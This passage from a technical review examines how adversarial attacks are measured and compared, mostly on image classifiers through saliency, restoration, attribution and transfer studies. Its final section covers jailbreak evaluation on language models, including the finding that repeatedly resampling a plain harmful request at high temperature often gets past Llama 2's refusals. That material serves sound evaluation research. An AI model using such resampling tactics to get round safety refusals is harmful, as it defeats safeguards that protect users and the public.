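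| Region | Share of energy | Salient before | Salient after | Lead of "cat" after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10% | yes | no | 1.0 |
| Body | 60% | yes | yes | 1.5 |
| Grass | 20% | no | no | −1.0 |
| Sky | 10% | no | yes | 2.0 |

Most of the change is on the dog's body, but the model's saliency moved from the head to the sky. Restoring the grass is the only single repair that makes "dog" the top prediction again, so the error depends most on the grass. A paper could claim that this attack targets the body, the sky or the grass, so it needs to state which measure it used.

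### One measure for each question

For location, the evaluator computes the share of the energy that falls inside a region:

energy share = ‖B ∘ δ‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂²

δ is the perturbation, and B ∘ δ is the part of it inside the region. In the example, 70% of the energy falls on the dog. This share means little without the size of the region. The dog covers half the picture, so an attack that changed every pixel equally would score 50%.

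To compare saliency maps, the evaluator takes the most salient cells before and after the attack and computes the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets. This is the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in either. In this example, the most salient cells are the head and body before the attack and the body and sky after it. The sets share one cell out of three, so the IoU is 0.33.

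For restoration, the evaluator puts back the original pixels in a region and runs the model again:

recovery rate = images whose correct label returns / altered images that fooled the model

Restoring a larger region usually recovers more images, so this rate needs a comparison with random regions of the same size.

### Where attacks put their changes

*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu et al., 2019) measured location and restoration for four attacks on ImageNet: I-FGSM; CW; EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to CW; and Str, which favours changes concentrated in a few groups of pixels.

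The location score is the square root of the share of the perturbation's energy that falls in the most salient 30% of a class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. Across 5,000 examples, Str scored highest and I-FGSM lowest, and two other ways of drawing the map gave similar results. I-FGSM changes nearly every pixel by a similar amount, so its score should be near √0.3, or about 0.55, wherever the salient region lies. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that it avoids the object.

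The researchers then restored one small square of the image at a time. They measured each square's effect by adding the fall in the wrong label's logit to the rise in the true label's logit. For CW, EAD and Str, squares with larger changes tended to have larger effects. The link was weaker for I-FGSM, so for attacks that alter the whole image, the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

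Comparing the two effects also shows how a region contributes to the error:

r = log₂(fall in the wrong label's logit / rise in the true label's logit)

If restoring a square lowers the wrong label's logit by 4 and raises the true label's by 1, r is 2. Xu and colleagues treat a square as mainly promoting the wrong label if r is above 1 and mainly suppressing the true one if r is below −1. Two attacks could use the same square in these two different ways, and a simple recovery rate would not show the difference.

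In one example, they confined an attack to the region that was salient for the true label, "flatworm". The attack then needed a much larger perturbation to reach the label "knot", and the largest change in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2. They explain that the attack also has to create evidence for the knot, which belongs in a different part of the picture.

### When one repair isn't enough

Restoring one region at a time can miss regions that act as backups for each other. If the changes to the head and the grass are each enough to cause the error, restoring only one of them won't correct it, so neither region seems to matter.

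Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's gain among its members. They run the attack many times, each time allowing it to change only certain regions, and record how large a perturbation it needs. With two regions, the results might be:

| Regions the attack may change | Perturbation needed |
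|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Head | 3 |
| Grass | 6 |
| Both | 2 |

Adding the head saves 7 if it comes first (from 10 to 3) and 4 if the grass comes first (from 6 to 2), so its Shapley value is 5.5. The grass saves 4 if it comes first and 1 if the head does, so its value is 2.5. The two values add up to the total saving of 8. An attack can't succeed without changing anything, so for the "neither" case the researchers let it change a border added around the picture.

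This shows which regions an attack needs to change to keep the perturbation small when it can adapt, whereas restoration shows which parts of a finished perturbation cause the error.

Wang, Lin and colleagues compared CW under the L2 norm with BIM under L-infinity on three networks and four datasets, dividing each image into 64 regions. They measured how much the two attacks' maps overlap with a version of intersection over union (IoU) for graded maps. It scales each map to run from 0 to 1, then divides the sum of the smaller values at each position by the sum of the larger ones. The average IoU was 0.68 to 0.76 for the maps of Shapley values and 0.47 to 0.67 for the maps of perturbation size. The researchers conclude that the two attacks depend on similar regions but change the pixels differently.

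Two attacks that look different in pixel space could therefore be exploiting the same weakness. But each average covers only ten samples, and the study gives no baseline. Two maps of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an IoU of about 0.5, and unrelated maps with most values near the middle would score higher. Comparing the Shapley maps of different pictures would show how much of the 0.68 to 0.76 is specific to the image. The scaling also exaggerates small differences. BIM changes all regions by nearly the same amount, so stretching its map to the full range may turn tiny variations into a pattern.

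The parts of the input that an attack exploits also depend on how the victim was trained. The researchers grouped pixels whose joint effect on the logits differed from the sum of their separate effects. In ordinary networks attacked with CW, 56% to 69% of these groups lay mainly on the object, compared with 79% to 90% in networks trained on adversarial examples. Because the researchers had cropped the pictures to the object, even a random group would often have landed on it, but the cropping can't explain the difference between the two kinds of network.

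### How far does the model's saliency move?

*Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation* (Wu, Sang and colleagues, 2018) compared Grad-CAM maps before and after an attack on 38,245 ImageNet pictures that Inception v3 had classified correctly. The attack took a single step towards the least likely label and fooled the network on 74.1% of the pictures. Each map had 64 cells. The table gives the average IoU of the most salient cells, and its last column gives the approximate IoU for randomly chosen cells.

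| Cells kept | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

The saliency maps shifted more when the attack succeeded, but they also shifted a lot when it failed, so a shift in saliency isn't enough to cause an error. IoU rises with the number of cells kept, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both keep the same number.

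Repeating the attack shifted the saliency maps further. After one, two and three rounds, the success rate was 74.1%, 96.8% and 98.1%, and the IoU for successful attacks was 0.45, 0.28 and 0.21. The third round raised the success rate by only 1.3 percentage points but reduced the IoU by a quarter. So PGD may seem to shift saliency more than DeepFool unless the evaluator first matches their confidence.

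The saliency map before the attack also matters. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of pictures where the salient region overlapped poorly with the object (an IoU below 0.5). Saliency shifts reported in two papers may therefore differ only because the papers used different pictures.

Wu and colleagues studied only one kind of attack. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 to compare PGD with the pixel attack, which changes a few pixels strongly and needs no gradients. Under the pixel attack, saliency moved towards the changed pixels or away from them. The saliency map for the wrong label changed a lot, while the map for the true label hardly changed. Under PGD, saliency spread out around the object for both labels. In the Grad-CAM maps, PGD badly distorted the region for the true label, and the wrong label's region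 came to resemble the one that had supported the true label.

Kotyan and Vargas suggest that such differences help explain why a defence can stop one attack and not another, but they don't test any defences. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, and they don't measure how often each pattern occurs. The two attacks differ in both norm and access to the model, so we can't tell whether PGD spreads saliency because it changes every pixel or because it uses gradients. Testing a version of PGD limited to a few pixels would help separate the two explanations.

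### Can a map find the attacked region?

Saliency maps are usually hard to check because nobody knows which pixels the model used. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer, 2019) gets around this by confining BIM to one segment of each picture, then testing whether the map highlights that segment.

They started with 112 of their own photographs and attacked up to ten segments of each, always with the target label "wolf spider". This gave 608 successful attacks on Inception v3. They tested three methods:

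- Classic saliency uses the gradient on each pixel.
- Guided backpropagation also uses gradients, but drops the negative ones at each layer as it works back through the network.
- LIME tries many altered versions of the picture and fits a simple model that estimates how much each patch contributed to the answer.

For each attack, the researchers took 20 different-sized sets of top-ranked pixels and measured their overlap (IoU) with the attacked segment. LIME had the best average rank of the three methods at 1.36, followed by guided backpropagation at 2.06 and classic saliency at 2.58. All three did better than randomly chosen pixels.

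This is good evidence that the maps contain some information about the attack's location. But LIME may have had an advantage because it selects whole patches and the attacks also covered whole segments. Scattered pixels would overlap less with a segment even if each pixel were well chosen. The experiment also used only one attack and one target, so it can't show whether LIME would work as well for a perturbation spread thinly over the picture.

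### Souri and colleagues' input maps

Souri and colleagues took another approach, using a method that Levin and colleagues had developed to connect parameter saliency, which scores each filter by how unusual its loss gradient is, to the pixels:

1. Compute the saliency of every filter for the altered image.
2. Make a copy of this list and multiply the scores of the most salient filters by a large number (100 in Levin and colleagues' work).
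3. Measure the cosine distance between the two lists.
4. Compute the gradient of that distance on each pixel and drop the sign.

As a formula, with ŝ as the original list and s′ as the copy:

M = |∇ₓ D(ŝ, s′)|

A pixel has a high value if changing it slightly would strongly affect how much the chosen filters stand out. The map therefore links an attack's effect inside the network to parts of the image.

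Souri and colleagues show example maps from Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that highlight different regions for different attacks. They conclude that different attacks most strongly activate filters with different functions. But their evidence is entirely visual, with no IoU between attacks, energy share or average over many images. They also don't show how much the map changes when the same attack runs twice from different starting points. Differences between attacks would have to exceed this variation to support their conclusion.

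Confidence alone may change which filters are most salient, so a fair comparison would also match confidence and use the same filters for every attack.

Levin and colleagues have better evidence for the method, but it comes from ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. In one case, ResNet-50 labelled a great white shark "killer whale", and the saliency map highlighted a seal and a boat. Covering the seal alone didn't correct the label, but covering all the most salient areas did. When the researchers pasted the salient region into 40 other pictures of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39.

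In a larger test, they also covered the most salient pixels outside the object in misclassified ImageNet pictures. The model's confidence in the true label rose and its confidence in the wrong label fell, both significantly. Covering the same number of random pixels had no significant effect. Running the same test on images from PGD, CW and DeepFool would quantify what Souri and colleagues showed in pictures, especially if the evaluator restored the original pixels instead of covering them.

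### Maps that hardly change

If an attack makes a model label a dog as a cat, a saliency map that looks the same before and after the attack can't explain the error, though it may still be good at locating the dog. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked VGG-16 with FGSM, BIM and CW and found that nearly all the saliency methods they tried gave maps that looked the same for clean and altered pictures.

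Gu and Tresp argue that the logits of different labels often depend on the same pixels, so the evaluator should look at the difference between the labels' saliency maps. Suppose the saliency of three pixels is 4, 4 and 2 for "dog" and 3, 3 and 4 for "cat". Dividing each map by its sum gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, 0.3, 0.4. Subtracting the dog's map from the cat's and dropping negative values leaves 0, 0 and 0.2, so only the third pixel has a larger share of the saliency for "cat" than for "dog". Gu and Tresp did this with guided backpropagation, separately for each colour. When they disturbed the pixels that this map marked on images produced by the CW attack, the model recovered more of its accuracy than with the other maps.

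A second problem is that some saliency maps barely depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. A useful map should change a lot in both tests.

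Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, producing maps much like those of an edge detector, which uses no model. This weakens Kotyan and Vargas's comparison, because they drew their saliency maps with guided backpropagation. Their Grad-CAM maps are more trustworthy.

Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over scaled versions of the picture, the outline of a bird stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the values, but dropped to about zero when they kept the signs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review, points out that maps that looked alike sometimes differed numerically.

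*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the pictures used. If a photograph contains one object, a map may highlight it whether or not the network is trained. The researchers therefore built pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. Maps from both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that decided the label and differed from those of an untrained network.

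So guided backpropagation can contain information about the model, which also fits Gu and Tresp's results. But a task with two separate objects is much easier than locating the cause of an attack. An adversarial example often has the same object and the same edges as the original, and guided backpropagation did badly on such cases in the first tests.

### Maps that an attacker can control

An attacker can also design a perturbation to change a saliency map or keep it intact. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies that manipulated saliency maps, and Xu and colleagues describe a study that fooled a classifier while preserving the map for its predicted label. An unchanged map is therefore weak evidence that an attack left a region alone.

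Xu and colleagues reply that hiding an attack may be harder than this suggests. In their examples, the attack changed the maps for both the true label and the wrong one, so an attacker would have to preserve both. That is a good reason to draw both maps, but Xu and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to preserve them. Restoration is harder to fool because it checks the model's answer directly.

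A study that uses saliency maps should run the random-weight test on its own victim model and report correlations with and without signs. It also needs the same controls as a comparison of layers, namely equally large noise and a perturbation made for a different picture. A restoration test should compare the chosen region with random regions that match it in both area and perturbation energy. Suppose restoring the salient region corrects 60% of the errors, and restoring random regions of the same area corrects 35%. If the salient region holds twice as much of the perturbation, the gap may only reflect that restoring it removed more of the perturbation.

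### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches, and Islam and colleagues also compared each patch's activations before and after an attack. They found the same gradual change in the middle layers as for the classification token. However, the patches whose activations change may not show where the attack altered the picture. Attention mixes information between patches, so by a late layer the activations for one patch may have changed because of pixels somewhere else.

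Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps---and What Hurts*, use a map that gives each patch a positive score if it supports a label and a negative score if it opposes it. They propose comparing clean and altered images by the ratio of the two:

PNR = sum of positive scores / (sum of negative scores without their signs + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With scores of 3, 1 and −2, the ratio is about 2. The ratio stays the same if the 3 moves from the dog to the grass, so it can detect a change in the balance of evidence but not a change in its location. It would need to be used alongside an IoU.

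Another option is to compare attention maps, as *PA-Attack* (2026) does for the vision encoder of a model that handles images and text. The AttackVLM-ii attack narrowed the encoder's attention to small regions, such as a plate instead of the food on it, while PA-Attack kept attention spread over both. This comparison again uses a few images, and PA-Attack's maps partly reflect its design because it uses attention to guide its changes.

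Attention weights may also fail to reveal small attacks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, small enough perturbations leave the attention weights almost unchanged. If large transformers behave similarly, an attack could change the contents of the patches without changing where the model attends.

### Frequency bands instead of regions

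Regions are a poor way to divide a perturbation that covers the whole image evenly. An evaluator can instead divide it into frequency bands and apply the same measures to those. Low frequencies hold broad shifts in brightness, and high frequencies hold fine speckle.

Suppose an attack changes two neighbouring pixels by 3 and 1. The broad part of this perturbation is the average, (2, 2), and the fine part is the remainder, (1, −1). Their energies (sums of squares) are 8 and 2, which add up to the original 10, so the broad, low-frequency part has 80% of the energy. To test which part the error depends on, the evaluator removes one part of the perturbation and runs the model again. If the model still classifies a dog as "cat" without the fine part but correctly classifies it as "dog" without the broad part, the error depends on the broad part. Unlike blurring the altered image, this test preserves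 the original image's detail.

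## Do internal differences identify an attack or predict its effects?

Suppose an evaluator finds that PGD mostly disturbs a network's last layers and DeepFool its early ones. This difference is more useful if the evaluator can use it to identify which attack made an image, predict which other models the attack will fool, or find which part of the network to repair to correct the error. Most comparisons of layers, neurons and regions don't test any of these uses.

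### Recognising an attack from its traces

Attack attribution means identifying, from an altered image, the algorithm that made it. Souri and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to sort images into six groups, one for unaltered images and one each for PGD, DeepFool, the patch and the two versions of CW. Guessing among six equal groups would be right about 17% of the time.

| Input to the recognition network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
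|---|---|---|
| Altered image | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| Altered image and true perturbation | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| Altered image and estimated perturbation | 94.2% | 85.5% |

A defender rarely has the original image, so they usually can't compute the true perturbation. Souri and colleagues therefore trained another network to reconstruct the original from the altered image. They then estimated the perturbation by subtracting the reconstruction from the altered image.

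They trained the two networks together, so the reconstruction network also learned to include in its estimate whatever helped recognition. The estimate may therefore contain clues that the true perturbation lacks. This could explain why, on Tiny ImageNet, the recognition network identified 75.3% of DeepFool's images from the estimate but only 64.0% from the true perturbation.

The experiment shows that attacks change the input in different ways, but not that they work differently inside the victim model, because the recognition network never receives the victim's activations. On CIFAR-10, the recognition network recognised 99.9% of the patch images, although most hadn't caused a ResNet-50 to make an error.

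Attacks that leave different traces can have the same effect. For example, a hypothetical victim model might have a single neuron that multiplies one pixel by 3, adds a second pixel, and passes on the result. An L-infinity attack changes the pixels by (1, 1), and an L2 attack changes them by (1.2, 0.4). The neuron's output rises by 3 · 1 + 1 = 4 under the L-infinity attack and by 3 · 1.2 + 0.4 = 4 under the L2 attack. The perturbations are easy to tell apart, but everything after the neuron is identical.

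### The method or its settings?

A recognition network may also learn an attack's settings instead of its method. For example, it could distinguish a patch from PGD by the area changed, since a patch covers a small square and PGD can change every pixel. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of the norm by training a network to distinguish CW, DeepFool and FGSM. The ranges below cover three victim models, and guessing would score 33%.

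| Dataset | All three attacks use L2 | CW uses L2, the others L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 66% to 78% | 99% to 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% to 78% | 50% to 58% |

On MNIST, different norms made the attacks almost perfectly recognisable. On CIFAR-10 they made recognition harder, perhaps because the L-infinity perturbations were fainter. The norm can therefore be a strong clue, but it doesn't explain all the results, since accuracy was well above chance even when all three attacks used L2. (Attacks that share a norm can still differ in size, so this doesn't isolate the method either.)

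Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, used a network to identify both the attack and its budget. The 17 groups were four attacks at four budgets each, plus a patch. Accuracy was 99.4% when the network was given the true perturbation and 54.8% when it was given the altered image. They also estimated the perturbation by subtracting a JPEG-compressed copy of the altered image from the altered image itself. Accuracy with this estimate was 85.1%, but it fell to 72.1% when they added four smaller budgets for the L2 version of PGD.

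They also checked whether the network might be using differences in the wrong labels. It probably wasn't, because L-infinity PGD and Square produced much the same wrong labels for pictures of a given class. So two attacks can leave distinct traces and still cause very similar errors.

Recovering an attack's exact settings is harder than naming the attack. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) trained networks on FGSM and PGD images made with extreme settings, then tested them on both extreme and intermediate settings. The networks separated FGSM from PGD well. But when PGD had taken 8, 12 or 16 steps, the best estimates of the number of steps had a root-mean-square error of 3.42. If the three settings were equally common, answering "12" every time would give a lower error, 3.27. The estimates of PGD's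 step size were more useful, with an error of 0.54 at best, compared with 0.82 for always giving the middle value.

### Unfamiliar attacks and victims

A recognition network can do well on familiar attacks without learning anything general about how attacks work. Souri and colleagues report no test on attacks or settings left out of training. *PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) does include a test on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers collected more than 180,000 images from 13 attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, and their network identified the right attack for 80.1% of the test images.

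Four of the 13 attacks were ordinary distortions (two kinds of random noise, blur and reduced contrast), which the network recognised almost perfectly. Assuming it got all four right, it averaged about 71% on the other nine. It often confused DeepFool, CW and a related attack, NewtonFool. Its accuracy on FGSM rose with the budget, from 74.9% at a budget of 2 to 94.5% at 16.

For unfamiliar attacks, Ambati and colleagues had the network predict only the attack's family (gradient-based, decision-based or universal). Its accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 84.7% for familiar attacks. With three equally common families, guessing would give 33%, so some of what the network had learned applied to new attacks, but not enough to identify their family reliably.

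The traces also depend on the victim. A network trained on attacks against ResNet-50 correctly identified 75.4% of new attacks on ResNet-50 but only 69.8% of those on Inception v3. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used seven types of attack on 135 victim models and found that a network can infer properties of the victim, such as its architecture and filter size, from the altered images. An attribution study should therefore run every attack on the same victims, or its network may learn to recognise the victims instead of the attacks.

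None of these networks received an internal measure as input. Souri and colleagues described their layer profiles but didn't use them to identify attacks. An evaluator could match the attacks on perturbation size and on the victim's confidence in the wrong label, train a network on the layer profiles alone, and test it at budgets not used in training. If the network could identify the attack, the profiles would contain information about the method that size and confidence don't explain.

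### Does similarity between networks predict transfer?

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether an attack on one image classifier is more likely to fool another that processes pictures in a similar way. They compared the layers of each pair among 20 classifiers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), and also tried a version that averages only layers at similar depths. Neither score correlated consistently with transfer across attacks and architectures.

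They then trained a decision tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the transfer rate from the similarity score and the two networks' layer counts. They compared its mean squared error with that of always predicting the average rate:

improvement = 1 − (error of the tree / error of the average)

A perfect tree would score 100%, and a negative score means that the average would have been a better guess.

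| Attacks | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 95% | 99% |
| CW | 94% | 98% |
| White-box | −34% | −15% |
| PGD and FGSM | −19% | −6% |
| All | −2% | −25% |

The black-box and CW attacks had average transfer rates of 92% to 94%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so there was little variation to predict, though Klause and Bunzel see these results as promising. For PGD and FGSM, whose rates varied most, the tree's predictions were less accurate than using the average rate.

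Even the good scores may have little to do with similarity. The researchers split the pairs of networks at random, so each network in the test probably also appeared in many training pairs. The layer count could be enough to recognise a network, and some victims had much higher transfer rates than others (87.3% on average for the largest RegNet and 68.0% for SqueezeNet). A tree could therefore learn each victim's usual rate without using the similarity score. Leaving whole networks out of the training data would test this, as would training a tree on only the layer counts.

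The transfer rates are also hard to believe. CW and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change that fools a model, apparently transferred about 92% to 93% of the time, compared with 75% for targeted PGD and only 46% for untargeted PGD. These figures would look much more ordinary if they were the share of images that the victim models still classified correctly, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss. That reading wouldn't change the tree's errors, but it would reverse the conclusions about which attacks transfer best.

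### Why similar activations aren't enough

Transfer depends on how the victim's loss responds to a perturbation made for the surrogate. If the attack takes a small step of L2 size ε along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss rises by about:

ε · ‖g_victim‖ · cos θ

Here g_victim is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the pixels, and θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. Suppose network A's gradient has length 1, network B's has length 4, and the cosine is 0.5. With ε = 1, an attack computed on A raises B's loss by 2, while an attack computed on B raises A's loss by 0.5.

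*Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) found that FGSM attacks transferred differently from a MobileNet to a ResNet than in the reverse direction, and concluded that transfer in one direction provides no information about transfer in the other. CKA can't express this difference because it gives a pair of networks the same score in both directions.

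The formula also suggests that similar gradients should predict transfer better than similar activations. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) supports the part about gradients. It found that transfer correlated strongly with gradient similarity and with the surrogate's smoothness (how little its gradient changes as the image changes), and that both predicted transfer clearly better than the surrogate's accuracy did.

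Two networks can share every adversarial example while their activations differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) analyses two networks that give identical outputs, although the second network's activations are a rotated version of the first's, with the next layer's weights adjusted to compensate. Any altered image that fools one network also fools the other. But a perturbation added directly to the activations usually won't transfer, because the same change in activations affects the two networks' outputs differently.

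In the simplest case, the networks have the same two neurons in opposite order. They look different when compared neuron by neuron, although attacks on the input transfer perfectly. CKA handles this case correctly because it ignores rotations and reflections. But if one network multiplies a neuron's activations by 10 and divides the next layer's weight on that neuron by 10, CKA can fall even though the outputs don't change and every altered image still transfers. If the two neurons originally varied equally and independently, CKA falls from 1 to 0.71.

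Evidence from real networks is mixed. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) tested adversarial examples made for a VGG-16 on three other CIFAR-10 models. The examples fooled these models but produced different representations in them, so the study concludes that transfer isn't caused by the same features becoming active.

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) used attacks that make a picture's internal representation resemble that of a chosen target picture. It made 9,900 such examples for each source network and measured how close their representations were to those of their targets in other networks. The resemblance carried over to some degree to a DenseNet-121, even from source networks without adversarial training, which the study suggests may explain why wrong labels also transferred well to that model. Shared representations may therefore help some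 attacks transfer without being necessary for all of them.

Similarity between surrogate and target is even harder to use outside the laboratory. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of real computer vision systems, concludes that it isn't a suitable way to describe transfer, or at least not a straightforward one. Chance also affects transfer. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), two surrogates trained in the same way from different random starting weights differed noticeably in how well their attacks transferred to 100 target models. A similarity score is therefore useful only if it predicts differences larger than those that come from retraining the same surrogate.

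### Predicting which defence will work

An internal measure would be especially useful if it predicted which defence stops an attack. Kotyan and Vargas compared saliency maps but tested no defences. Puccetti and colleagues predicted detection, but they used image distortions instead of internal measures.

An evaluator could use internal measurements of many attacks on an undefended model to predict how often several defences stop each attack. The evaluator should include attacks that weren't used to build the prediction, and compare the results with a prediction from perturbation size and confidence alone. If a layer profile predicts that blurring will stop DeepFool but not PGD, for example, the prediction may only reflect that DeepFool's images lie closer to the decision boundary.

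### Repairing the activations

Attribution and prediction both rely on correlations. To find out whether certain neurons cause an error, an evaluator has to change them:

1. Run the original image and save its activations.
2. Run the altered image up to the chosen layer.
3. Replace the activations of the suspected neurons with the saved ones.
4. Let the network finish, and check whether the correct label returns.

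Suppose an attack changes the activations of three neurons in the last layer by +5, +1 and −2, and these changes raise the wrong label's score relative to the true label's by 0, 2 and 2, respectively. If the true label led by 3 before the attack, the wrong label now leads by 1. Restoring the first neuron's original activation doesn't reduce that lead, although that neuron changed most. Restoring either of the other two puts the true label back in front by 1.

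The evaluator should replace only part of a layer. In a simple chain of layers, replacing a whole layer always restores the original answer, because everything later depends on that layer alone. Since this is true of every layer, the evaluator could not use the result to tell where the attack acts.

Silencing the neurons, usually by setting them to zero, doesn't require the original image. But zero may be an unusual value for a neuron, so silencing can cause new errors or correct old ones by accident. The evaluator should also silence the same neurons on unaltered images and count how many correct answers become wrong.

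Both methods need a comparison with random neurons. As with image regions, the random ones should match the suspected ones both in number and in how much the attack changed them. Here are invented results for a layer in which the evaluator restores 20 neurons at a time:

| Neurons restored | Share of the layer's change removed | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 40% | 60% |
| Random | 5% | 10% |
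| Random, with equally large changes | 40% | 50% |

The suspected neurons seem six times as important as random ones mostly because intervening on them undoes more of the attack. Random neurons with equally large changes correct nearly as many errors, so the choice of neurons can explain only the remaining 10 points of the advantage.

To compare two attacks, the evaluator can find each one's neurons on half the images and restore them on the other half, under both attacks. These results are invented too:

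| Neurons restored | PGD errors corrected | DeepFool errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| PGD's | 60% | 20% |
| DeepFool's | 25% | 55% |
| Random, matched in number and size of change | 15% | 15% |

If each set of neurons mainly repaired its own attack's errors, that would be strong evidence that the attacks act through different neurons. The errors would also need to be matched for confidence, because almost any small repair might correct DeepFool's narrow errors. A failed repair wouldn't prove that the neurons are irrelevant, since other neurons might be enough to keep the error in place.

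### Published interventions

In a related test on the input, Souri and colleagues replaced the altered CIFAR-10 images with their reconstructions. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 2.1% to 90.9% under PGD and from 0.1% to 88.2% under the L2 version of CW. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.3% to only 37.8%, compared with 65.1% on clean images.

These gains show that much of the damage is reversible, but they don't show which neurons or layers were responsible. The researchers also trained the reconstruction network to make a classifier give the same answer as for the original image, so some of the gain may come from adding evidence for the right label, not only from removing the perturbation.

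Levin and colleagues switched off salient filters in a network, but they tested this only on ordinary mistakes, not on attacks. Kulkarni and Weng's defence is better evidence about attacks, because keeping the neurons important to the predicted label helped more than keeping the same number of random ones. However, the attack may not have affected the two sets of neurons equally.

The table shows how far each measure has got. A dash means that the studies discussed above didn't report that test for the measure.

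| Measure | Names the attack | Predicts transfer | Survives an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer profiles of activations | – | – | – |
| CKA between networks | – | not consistently | – |
| Gradient similarity between networks | – | yes | – |
| Parameter saliency | – | – | on ordinary mistakes |
| Neurons important to a label | – | – | yes, with small gains under attack |

The evidence therefore best supports using gradient similarity to choose a surrogate and using the neurons important to a label to explain errors under attack. Neither result shows that two attack algorithms work through different mechanisms. The layer profiles that Souri and colleagues found for PGD and DeepFool are only descriptive until someone uses them to recognise new attacks or repairs the layers they identify.

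## How are attacks on language models compared?

An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list, so a program can easily check whether an attack changed the label. A language model writes text, and its developers train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to answer such a request anyway.

A judge, usually another language model, has to classify each answer as harmful or not. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next, because the victim model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Many jailbreaks are also families of attacks, with settings that the researcher has to choose.

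### The counting rule can decide the result

As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a jailbreak's success rate normally counts requests and not attempts. A researcher who makes several attempts at each request needs a rule for combining the results. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, then over K attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

chance that every attempt succeeds = p^K

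An attack that works 10% of the time succeeds at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. Here are three invented attacks that all have a success rate of 10% on a single try:

| Attack | One try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works 10% of the time on every request | 10% | 65% | about 0% |
| B always works on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |
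| C works half the time on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest | 10% | 20% | 0.02% |

A is much better for someone who needs only one harmful answer, while B is much better if every try has to work.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that counted success differently for two attack methods. It reported a success rate of 89% for a method that varies the victim's sampling settings and 31% for one that adds an optimised string to the request. The first method got 392 tries per request (eight responses under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising response. The second method got one try. A request that works on only 1% of tries would have a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the two rates don't show which method is better. A fairer test would also give the second method 392 tries, using strings from earlier in its search.

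They then sampled 49 responses under each setting from two Llama 2 models. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success rose with temperature. Higher temperatures gave many previously hopeless requests a small chance of working and made other requests less likely to work, so the attack became more like A and less like B.

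Repeating a request without any jailbreak can also work well. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is weak evidence that the best jailbreak works better than repetition.

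Some of that 83% isn't harmful. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. But the jailbreaks were tested on the same kind of requests, so a new jailbreak that gets many tries should still have to beat plain repetition.

### Ten verdicts instead of one

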